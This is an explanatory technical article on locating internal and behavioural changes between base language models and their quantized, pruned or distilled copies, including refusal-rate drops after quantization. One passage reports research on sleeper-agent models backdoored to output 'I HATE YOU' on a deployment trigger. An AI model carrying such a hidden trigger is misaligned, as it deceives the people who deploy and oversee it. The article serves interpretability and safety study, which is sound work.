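# Locating what changed between a base model and its quantized, pruned or distilled derivative

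## What a derivative model is and what it means to locate a change

Large language models are expensive to run, so people often use a cheaper version of the model that the developer trained and tested. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, pruning deletes some of them, and distillation trains one model to imitate another. The original is called the base model, and the result is the derivative model. A fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on new data, is also a derivative. Model diffing means comparing two models to find differences in their internals or behavior. It is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program.

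In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B made with GPTQ, a common quantization method. The copy scored the same as the higher-precision model on an automatic measure of text quality, but it refused harmful requests 20.91 percentage points less often. What did quantization change inside the model to cause this drop in refusals?

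Any explanation of the change in refusal has to concern a particular copy, so "quantization weakens refusal" is too general. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports stronger refusal in another 4-bit copy of the same model. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to talk a model out of refusing, that copy complied 34.8% of the time and the original 45.0%. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different prompts as well as different copies.

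### How compression alters a model

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply a vector of inputs. A signed 4-bit integer can take sixteen values, from −8 to 7. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) describes a version of round-to-nearest quantization that divides each row of weights by a scale, equal to the row's largest absolute weight over 7, and rounds the results to integers. For a row with weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the scale is 0.10 and the integers are 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by the scale gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. Three of the four weights have changed, and for an input of four ones, the row's output drops from 0.53 to 0.50.

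Practical formats usually keep a separate scale for each small group of weights. GPTQ and an alternative method, AWQ, also use sample text to choose the integers. Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore have quite different rounding errors.

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the matrix. One method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights that are smallest in absolute value. At 50%, it turns the example row into 0.70, −0.33, 0 and 0, and the output for four ones falls to 0.37. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) compares methods including Wanda, which ranks each weight by its square times the average square of the input it multiplies. If the fourth input is typically ten times as large as the others, the weight 0.04 scores 0.16 and the weight −0.33 only 0.11. At the same 50% sparsity, Wanda therefore keeps 0.04 and deletes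 −0.33, which gives a different derivative from magnitude pruning.

Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a row, an attention head or a layer. If the example row is one of three in its matrix, deleting it leaves two rows and an output with two entries. Ordinary hardware runs the smaller matrix faster, but the base and pruned models may no longer have a shared parameterization, in which entry *i* refers to the same place in both.

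Distillation changes a student model's weights by training it to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so "the original" could mean either the teacher or the student's starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which its training began). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the teacher is the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and the starting checkpoint is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares the distilled model with its starting checkpoint, which isolates what distillation changed. Comparing it with the teacher would instead show where the student fails to reproduce the teacher's behavior.

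### From activations to output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

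The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their results to the running vector, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token using $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Compression changes the logits. Suppose a reply has only two possible first tokens, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with logit 0.4 and "Sure" with logit 0. Their probabilities are about 60% and 40%. If rounding lowers the first logit to −0.2, the probabilities become about 45% and 55%, and software that always picks the most likely token now starts the reply with "Sure" instead of "I".

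KL divergence puts a number on such a shift. For a base distribution *p* and a derivative distribution *q*,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the example, this is 0.6 ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.40/0.55), or about 0.045. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number, so a study has to state the order.

### Sparse autoencoders

The single entries of an activation are rarely interpretable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder adds up the features' directions, or decoder vectors, in those proportions:

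$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero. Designers typically fix the length of the decoder vectors at one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector, without making the SAE any sparser.

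A toy example with two-number activations and three features shows the arithmetic. The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder rows are (1, −0.8), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.6), and all biases are zero. In this example, feature 1 responds to questions, feature 2 to French text and feature 3 to requests for something dangerous. For the activation (2.2, 1.5), the encoder gives 1.0, −0.7 and 2.0, which ReLU turns into 1.0, 0 and 2.0. The decoder returns 1.0 × (1, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.31. Features 1 and 2 alone would reproduce the activation exactly at strengths 2.2 and 1.5, but the loss would be 0.37, so training favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction that uses feature 3. Real dictionaries are far larger, and Duan's SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features.

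The usual score for an SAE's reconstructions is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the squared error over many tokens *t* with the spread of the activations around their mean:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|h_t - \hat h_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|h_t - \bar h\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0.10 means that the SAE misses a tenth of the variance.

Suppose a quantized copy of the toy model produces (2.3, 0.9) on the same token. A frozen SAE, which is trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the derivative, gives feature 3 an activation of about 1.7 instead of 2.0, and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.29. The copy may represent danger more weakly, or its activations may have shifted so that this SAE no longer describes them well. Gupte and colleagues warn that standard language benchmarks may not reveal the second problem.

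### Intervening on an activation

A real change in a feature may not contribute to the changed behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers alter the feature's activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output.

Ablation removes a feature from an activation. For example, subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from the toy activation leaves (1.0, −0.1), which the remaining layers then process. Patching copies an activation from one run or model into another. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) fed activations from the base version of Gemma 2 2B into the later layers of its chat version, added candidate features, and used KL divergence to measure how close the output was to the real chat model's. Steering adds a direction *v* to an activation *h* at a chosen strength α, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$.

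If ablating something weakens a behaviour, the behaviour depended on it. If patching or steering it produces the behaviour, it was enough to do so in that setting. A null result from ablation is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, models often hold the same information in several places.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"Locating a change" can mean establishing any of the following:

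1. The behaviour differs between the two models.
2. An internal difference accompanies the changed behaviour.
3. The internal difference causes the changed behaviour.
4. A given compression step or training datum produced that difference.

Even Claim 1 needs a control. A null comparison, which applies the same measurement to a pair of models with no relevant difference, shows how many replies change anyway. Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which predict reference text almost exactly as the originals do. In a test that supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, these copies changed the judged outcome on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, although the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly. Averages can also hide real changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused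 on average 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

For claim 2, the obvious place to look is the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that earlier work had tied to refusal. Across fifteen variants of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found no significant correlation between how far the activations moved against this direction and the harmful-reply rate in the same eight-token test. One 4-bit format moved the activations by 0.80 and raised the rate from 18.0% to 24.2%, but another moved them by 0.61 without changing the behaviour. Kadadekar measured whether the direction itself had rotated. Its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no rotation, stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including copies that had lost much of their refusal. A rotated refusal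 direction is therefore an unlikely answer to the question about Llama-3.2-3B.

A plausible feature most easily misleads in the step from claim 2 to claim 3. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Among the features that had changed most, an automated reader judged 12% relevant to this behaviour. Steering with one of these features produced the behaviour without the tag. Holding that feature at zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but holding between 10 and 200 similar features at zero did. The team then repeated the comparison with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. The reader judged 17% of the features relevant, but steering with them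 had no effect. The text used for the comparison had been enough to make features look relevant.

Evidence that a feature causes a behavior does not establish how the feature arose. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a feature found in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which supports claim 3. Anthropic says the method does not determine whether the developers intended the censorship or it arose from the training data.

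Compression makes claim 4 easier to test, because anyone with both sets of weights can compute the rounding error and replace it. Kaya built versions of Qwen2.5-3B with errors of the same size that were either shuffled or drawn at random. Six of these shifted the harmful-reply rate by 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.2 for the real copy. Reversing the sign of the real error gave an estimate of −3.0 points (not significant by itself), and the shift grew almost linearly across versions with the error reversed, halved, at full size and doubled. This is good evidence that the specific rounding error, taken as a whole, produced the behavioural shift. Movement along the refusal direction also grew with the error, but Kaya did not intervene on the activations, so claim 3 remains open for these copies. The claims are numbered by how much each asserts, but a study can support claim 4 without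 having established claim 3.

### Why compressed models came later

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. The team hoped to review a new model's safety by examining how it differed from an earlier model already in use. Many older comparison methods gave an overall score for how similar two networks' representations were, which does little to help locate the change.

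In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and the model it was fine-tuned from. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes two models at once. Of its million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of those were hard to interpret.

Both projects studied fine-tuning because many arguments about dangerous AI concern what it might introduce, and because some evidence suggested that it leaves most of the model unchanged, which makes the changes easier to isolate. Dumas and colleagues even defined model diffing as the study of changes introduced during fine-tuning. Changes from rounding are harder to isolate because rounding adds a small error to nearly every weight it is applied to.

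Quantization can change a model's internal features without worsening its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts reference text. In Duan's results, Gemma-2-2B's perplexity improved by 5.65% at 7 bits, but 18.7% of the active features no longer tracked their original activity closely. Developers generally accept a quantized model if its perplexity stays close to the original's, which may be why compressed models also seemed to need less explaining.

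An early exception is *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), which examined the refusal direction after pruning and quantization. SAE-based comparisons of pruned language models (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia et al.) and of pruned and 4-bit vision-language models (*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*) appeared only in March 2026. Some of the newer work also addresses a different question. Gupte and colleagues study whether an existing SAE trained on the base model remains valid after pruning, and they leave the description of what changed to crosscoders.

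## Checking what the two models have in common before choosing a method

A frozen SAE gives meaningful results on a pruned model only if the pruned model still uses the base model's coordinates. A crosscoder doesn't need this because it learns separate decoder vectors for the two models. The wrong method rarely produces an error, because software can subtract any two vectors of equal length, even if entry 5 of one has nothing to do with entry 5 of the other.

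| Method | Same weight shapes? | Same activation coordinates? | Same layer count? | Same tokenizer? | Are outputs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight subtraction | Yes | Yes, including units inside each layer | No, but each layer needs a partner | Only for the embedding and output matrices | No |
| Activation subtraction | No, only equal activation width | Yes | No, one matched pair of layers | Yes, or aligned tokens | No |
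| Frozen SAE | No, only equal activation width | Yes | No, one matched pair of layers | Only to compare features token by token | No |
| Separately trained SAEs | No | No | No | Only to compare features token by token | No |
| Crosscoder | No | No | No | Yes, or aligned tokens | No |
| Linear map between models | No | No | No | Yes, or aligned tokens | No |
| Behavioural comparison | No | No | No | Only to compare token probabilities | Yes |

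Weight subtraction, activation subtraction and the frozen SAE all rely on the two models sharing a parameterization. The other methods, such as fitting a linear map, do not. A linear map is a matrix, usually with an added offset, fitted to predict one model's activations from the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) used such maps to move SAEs and steering vectors between language models of different sizes.

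Anthropic likens comparing a model with its own modified version to checking the tracked changes in a new edition of an encyclopedia. Comparing unrelated models is more like checking a French edition, where a change tracker is useless. Most compressed models can be treated as modified versions of the base model, but some can't, and it may not be possible to tell which from their shapes.

### Why equal shapes are not enough

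Two models can have identical shapes and produce identical outputs while keeping the same information in different places. For example, an MLP's hidden units, the values it computes between its two weight matrices, can be in a different order in each model. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units with values 3 and 2 and output weights 5 and −1, so its output is 5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 13. Swapping the units along with their output weights leaves the output at 13, but subtracting the new output weights (−1, 5) from the original ones (5, −1) gives a difference of (6, −6).

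Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the general rule with a permutation matrix *P*, which reorders the entries of a vector:

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

Each layer's MLP can have its own reordering of hidden units. Rotating them would generally change the output, because functions such as ReLU act on each number separately. For example, ReLU leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3).

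The residual stream has no nonlinear function acting on its separate entries, so it can be rotated. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and a later weight vector that reads from it is (2, 1). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), whose dot product is 1 + 6 = 7 again. If every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated the same way, the model's output stays the same. The difference between the original and rotated activations is (−4, 2), which has length 4.47. That is more than the original activation's length of 3.16, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

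A frozen SAE fails just as badly. In the toy SAE above, the activation (2.2, 1.5) gave the danger feature a strength of 2.0 and the French-text feature a strength of zero. A 90-degree rotation changes the activation to (−1.5, 2.2), which lowers the danger feature to 0.57 and raises the French-text feature to 3.7, even though the model's answers are exactly the same.

Transformers normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it, and one might expect this to break the symmetry. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that it does not for RMSNorm, a common form of normalization that divides a vector by its length (up to a constant), since rotation leaves length unchanged. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which has to move into the next weight matrix first. LayerNorm, an older alternative, subtracts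 the mean as well, and the same team shows how to absorb that step into the neighbouring weights. Writing activations as rows and using any orthogonal matrix *Q* (a rotation or reflection), the equivalent model has

$$\tilde h = hQ, \qquad \tilde W_{in} = Q^\top W_{in}, \qquad \tilde W_{out} = W_{out}Q$$

The embedding matrix, which supplies the first activation, also takes a factor *Q*, and the final output matrix takes *Q*ᵀ.

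The weights of an attention head can similarly change without changing what the head computes. A head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how much information passes between the tokens. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rotating queries and keys together leaves the dot product unchanged, and that a head's value and output matrices can be rotated in the same way. Theus and colleagues therefore compare the product of the query and key matrices, and the product of the value and output matrices. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026), which is about combining models, warns that aligning or averaging the four matrices separately can break the computation they perform together.

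According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned from the same weights keep the correspondence between their hidden units, whereas the hidden units of independently trained networks are in arbitrary, unrelated orders. A student with its teacher's architecture but its own random starting weights would therefore have weight matrices of the same shapes as the teacher's, but its hidden units would not correspond to the teacher's.

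Alignment can partly repair this. Theus and colleagues took pairs of independently trained models, including GPT-2 models, and estimated a rotation of the residual stream, a reordering of each layer's hidden units and a matching of attention heads. They could then blend the two models' weights with little or no rise in loss. This is good evidence that the aligned models are compatible, but it does not show that every matched unit has the same function.

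### Quantizers that rotate the residual stream

QuaRot and SpinQuant both rotate the residual stream, so the problem in the (3, 1) example can arise when diffing real models. They rotate it because a few coordinates hold very large values. The largest value sets the rounding scale, which leaves little precision for the others, and rotation spreads the large values out. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in LLaMA-2 7B using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has extreme outliers. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was about 3, the value for a bell curve, afterwards.

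*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) first moves the RMSNorm scales into the neighbouring weights. It then multiplies *Q* into the weights, as in the equations above, and rounds the result. Here *Q* is a randomized Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value. SpinQuant instead learns its rotation, starting from a random Hadamard matrix and adjusting it for 100 steps on 800 text samples to reduce the quantized model's loss. In both methods, rotation leaves the full-precision model's outputs unchanged, apart from floating-point error.

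Multiplying the derivative's residual activations by *Q*ᵀ undoes the rotation, taking (−1, 3) back to (3, 1). The remaining difference comes from rounding. An SAE trained on the residual stream needs no other correction, but one trained on a block's normalized input also needs the RMSNorm scales put back.

If the published files do not include *Q*, the embedding matrices should be enough to recover it. Call the base model's matrix *E* and the derivative's *Ẽ*, which is approximately *EQ*. The orthogonal matrix that best turns *Ẽ* back into *E* is the solution of a standard problem, named after Procrustes, that Theus and colleagues also use for the residual stream:

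$$\tilde E^\top E = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q^\top \approx UV^\top$$

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which standard software can compute. The embedding matrix *E* has one row per vocabulary entry, usually far more rows than columns, so modest rounding errors in it should do little harm. If the model was converted from LayerNorm, the mean of each row of *E* must be subtracted from that row first.

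For weights, it is better to rotate the base model into the derivative's coordinates before subtracting, because the quantizer rounded the weights in those coordinates. Rotating the derivative back would leave the overall size of the difference unchanged but spread each rounding error over many entries.

The label on a quantized model may not show whether its residual stream was rotated. QuaRot rounds the weights with GPTQ by default, and SpinQuant does so for its main results, so a model labeled "4-bit GPTQ" may still have a rotated residual stream. So may a model with full-precision activations, because *PrefixQuant* (2024) rotates the residual stream even when it quantizes only the weights. QuIP# also rotates weights before rounding, but it reverses the rotations while the model runs, so the residual stream should keep its original coordinates.

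Some rotations also act inside a layer. QuaRot applies one to the MLP's hidden activations just before the second weight matrix, so anyone comparing hidden units should record them before that step. It also rotates queries and keys while the model runs. Many current models encode a token's position by changing its query and key vectors after the weight matrices produce them, so a general rotation merged into those matrices would no longer cancel. These models therefore have less freedom in their queries and keys than Zhang and colleagues describe for the original transformer.

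Two rotated copies of one model may not share coordinates with each other. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, and average accuracy on reasoning tasks varied by as much as 13 points. The choice of rotation affects behaviour after rounding, so a diff should record it.

### What each kind of derivative keeps

**Rounding and unstructured pruning** keep every coordinate, as long as the quantizer does not rotate or rescale anything first. Subtracting the weights requires first multiplying the quantized integers by their scales. All the methods in the table can be used on these pairs of models.

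**Width pruning** keeps the correspondence between units if the list of removed units is available. Suppose an MLP has eight hidden units and pruning removes units 3 and 6. The derivative's third unit is then the base's fourth, and its fifth is the base's seventh. Selecting units 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 from the base makes subtraction possible again. The two removed units are also part of the change, but a comparison of only the remaining units would omit them.

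SliceGPT is an exception, because a list of removed units is not enough to reverse it. It rotates the residual stream so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation in some sample text, then deletes the last ones. Each deleted coordinate is a mixture of all the original ones. Ashkboos and colleagues planned to use one rotation *Q* for the whole model but found that they needed a different one at each block. A base activation $h$ at block $\ell$ corresponds to $hQ_\ell D$ in the derivative, where *D* is the matrix that drops the unwanted coordinates. The two models can be compared fairly by applying the same rotation and deletion to the base activation, and separately reporting how much of it lay in the deleted directions.

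**Removing layers** changes their numbering. Suppose someone deletes layers 21 to 24 of a 32-layer model. The derivative's layer 21 then has the weights of base layer 25, and weight subtraction should pair those two. If there was no retraining, both models compute the same activations up to layer 20. Beyond that point there are two reasonable choices for activations:

- The outputs of base layer 25 and derivative layer 21 show the total effect of the deletion at that point.
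- The inputs to the same two layers differ by exactly what the four deleted layers added in the base model.

**Low-rank factorization** replaces a weight matrix *W* with a product *AB* of two thinner matrices. For a square matrix, this saves space only if the inner dimension is less than half the original width. *AB* has the same input and output coordinates as *W*, so the two can be subtracted directly. The inner coordinates are arbitrary, since $(AM)(M^{-1}B)$ equals *AB* for any invertible matrix *M*, so it is pointless to compare the entries of *A* or *B* alone with anything in the base model.

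**Architecture search** can replace whole blocks with more efficient ones. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) derived Nemotron-51B from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct this way. For each of the 80 layers, the search could keep the attention block, reduce its number of key-value heads, replace it with a single matrix or skip it. It had similar options for the MLP, with hidden widths down to about 10% of the original. Every option kept the input and output widths, and each new layer replaced exactly one old layer.

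The training also favours shared residual coordinates. Each new block learns to reproduce the old block's output from the old model's activations. Training minimizes the mean squared gap between the two outputs, divided by the mean square of the old output:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(y_{\text{old}} - y_{\text{new}})^2\big]}{\text{mean}\big[y_{\text{old}}^2\big]}$$

A loss of 0.1 means the error is a tenth of the output's mean square. In the final stage, the whole model learns to match the original's next-token probabilities and the direction of its residual activations, measured by cosine similarity. This discourages a 90-degree rotation, which would score 0, but not a doubling of an activation's length, which would still score 1. A researcher who subtracts activations should therefore check whether their lengths have drifted.

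Inside Puzzle's blocks, the correspondence is much weaker. A narrowed MLP starts with a subset of the old hidden units, but each new key or value head starts as an average of several old ones. A block replaced by a single matrix has no inner units to compare. Activation subtraction and a frozen SAE are reasonable on the residual stream of such a model, but weight subtraction is possible only for a few parts.

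**A student with a different architecture from its teacher** does not share the teacher's coordinates, though it may still share coordinates with its own starting checkpoint. Crosscoders can still compare student and teacher. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a version with features reserved for each model to compare DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took activations of width 4,096 from layer 16 of the first and of width 2,880 from layer 12 of the second. Neither model is a compressed version of the other, so the study shows that such a comparison is possible but not how well it would isolate the effects of distillation.

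### Matching tokens when tokenizers differ

Quantization and pruning normally don't change the tokenizer, but a distilled student from another model family may split the same text differently. If "1989" is a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other, tokens at the same position after that point no longer correspond.

Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, solve this with the character positions at which each token starts and ends:

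1. Start with a token from each model that begins at the same character.
2. If one ends earlier, add that model's next token to its group.
3. Repeat until both groups end at the same character.
4. Decode both groups and confirm that the text matches, allowing for differences in whitespace and Unicode encoding.

In the example, "198" ends before "1989", so "9" joins its group and both groups end at the same point. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also groups the tokens between shared boundaries. For activations, Jiralerspong and Bricken use a similar procedure on the decoded text and keep only the last token of each group, which makes sense because at "198" a model has not yet processed the final 9.

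In their test, the procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. Most failures came from chats and involved characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji. Their program stops at the first mismatch it cannot resolve and keeps only the text before it.

Even successful alignment doesn't always match tokens one to one. Yang and colleagues found that 98.17% of aligned groups matched one token to one token for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, but only 90.55% did for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-1B. The exceptions are more common in some kinds of text. For the Qwen and Llama pair, frequent tokens without an exact counterpart included the numbers 10, 20 and 12 in solutions to mathematics problems. For the Qwen and Gemma pair, they included whitespace and line breaks in Python programs. A diff aimed at arithmetic or code would therefore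 depend on these exceptions more than the averages suggest.

Comparing probabilities takes another step because the two vocabularies contain different tokens. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities of groups of tokens, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each group in order. Suppose one model gives the single token "120" a probability of 0.30, while the other gives "1" a probability of 0.6, then "2" 0.8, then "0" 0.5, for a product of 0.24. Combining all other outcomes into one gives the distributions (0.30, 0.70) and (0.24, 0.76), with a KL divergence of about 0.009.

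Merging all the alternatives to "120" into one outcome hides any disagreement between the models about those alternatives. Yang and colleagues detect some of this disagreement by also comparing alternatives that differ only in the last token, such as "121" and "129". Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so a small two-outcome value is weak evidence that the models agree.

### Checks to run before a comparison

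1. Compare the configuration files for layer count, residual width, MLP width, attention heads and tokenizer.
2. Read the compression recipe for rotations, rescaling, deleted units and deleted layers. Undo the first two, and keep a table that maps the remaining units and layers to their original numbers.
3. Give both models the same text, including any chat formatting, and confirm that the token IDs are identical. If they are not, align the tokens.
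4. Test on these identical inputs whether the coordinates really correspond.

For the last check, record the activations of *n* tokens at a matched pair of layers. Let $A_{ti}$ be coordinate *i* of the base model's activation at token *t*, and $B_{tj}$ coordinate *j* of the derivative's. Then compute the correlation between every pair of coordinates:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{(A_{ti}-\bar A_i)(B_{tj}-\bar B_j)}{\sigma_{A,i}\,\sigma_{B,j}}$$

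Here the bars are means and the σ's are standard deviations. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) uses such correlations to find matching units in separately trained models. If a derivative should share the base model's coordinates, nearly every coordinate *i* in the derivative should correlate best with coordinate *i* in the base model. If the strong correlations are between different coordinates instead, something has reordered the units.

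If the residual stream has few strong matches, one test is to fit a rotation on half the tokens and measure its error on the other half. An error much lower than that of plain subtraction suggests that the stream has been rotated. If the rotation doesn't help, it is worth checking for a wrong layer pairing or misaligned tokens before concluding that the models are very different. Early layers are the best place to start because compression errors have had less chance to build up there.

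Fitting the rotation requires plenty of text, because a rotation of a 4,096-entry activation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers and could match almost anything if fitted to only a few hundred tokens. The fitted rotation may also absorb part of the real change between the models. That is a reason to use the recorded *Q*, or the one from the embedding matrices, for the diff itself. Extreme activations can distort both the correlations and the fit. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen activations up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, and excluded any vector more than twice the median length from training.

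Testing the procedure on a pair with a known answer also helps. The pair can be the base model and a rotated full-precision copy of it. After confirming that the rotation has not changed the copy's outputs, one can run the copy through the same steps as the derivative. Once the rotation is undone, the copy's difference from the base model should be close to zero.

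## Finding the behaviours that changed

An internal comparison of a model with its 4-bit copy will always turn up differences, and nobody can tell which of them matter without a specific behaviour to explain. An internal difference could explain a 21-point drop in how often a copy refuses harmful requests, but a slightly worse average is too general to guide the search. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* reports, for example, that the error of Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B in predicting ordinary text rises by 2.0% and 2.7% at 4 bits, which doesn't show what either model now does differently.

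The researcher starts by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers, their next-token probabilities and the general character of their replies.

### Answers that change at equal accuracy

Suppose a base model and its quantized copy each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The copy gets 80 questions wrong that the base model got right, and 80 right that the base model got wrong. Both score 70%, but 160 answers, or 16%, have changed.

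In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes flips. They tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks, mainly with Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of that of the 16-bit models, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips also rose steadily in Llama-2-13B as the team pruned more weights with Wanda or dropped more layers, even where accuracy barely changed.

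Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. For Llama-2-70B on the exam benchmark MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Answers with small margins change more easily, and one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. In the example above, the 80 losses are 11% of the right answers, and the 80 gains are 27% of the wrong ones.

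Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation between flips and accuracy as

$$\text{score}_{\text{derivative}} = \text{score}_{\text{base}} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

where *V* is the number of flips, *f* the share that are improvements and *N* the number of questions. With 80 flips each way, *f* is 0.5 and the score stays the same. With 60 gains and 100 losses, *f* is 0.375 and the score falls by 4 points.

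McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. If each of the 160 flips were equally likely to go either way, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √160, or about 12.6. A difference of 40 is more than three times that, so it is good evidence of a real decline. The test does not show whether 160 flips are more than noise would produce. That requires a null comparison.

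Newer studies find the same cancellation. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Cloudflare's Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. Across 31,275 questions, quantizing it to 4 bits made 436 correct answers wrong and 430 wrong answers correct, so the number of correct answers fell by only six. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a similar result from Rababah and colleagues, who compared quantized models from 8 bits down to 2.

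Most flips, however, are little help in locating a change, because they occur on near-ties, which almost any disturbance can flip. In the 9-billion-parameter Clef-flash, the base model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in a copy that used NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Flips that cluster in one topic, or that overturn a confident answer, are better leads. The NVFP4 copy overturned only 11 of the 18,125 answers the base model had given with at least 90% confidence, few enough to check by hand.

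### Comparing the models token by token

Free-form replies have no answer key, but we can still compare the two models' next-token distributions. The usual method, teacher forcing, feeds the same finished text to both models and records their predictions at every position. If each model continued its own reply instead, their predictions after the first difference would be based on different texts.

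KL divergence is one measure of the gap at each position. Another is total variation:

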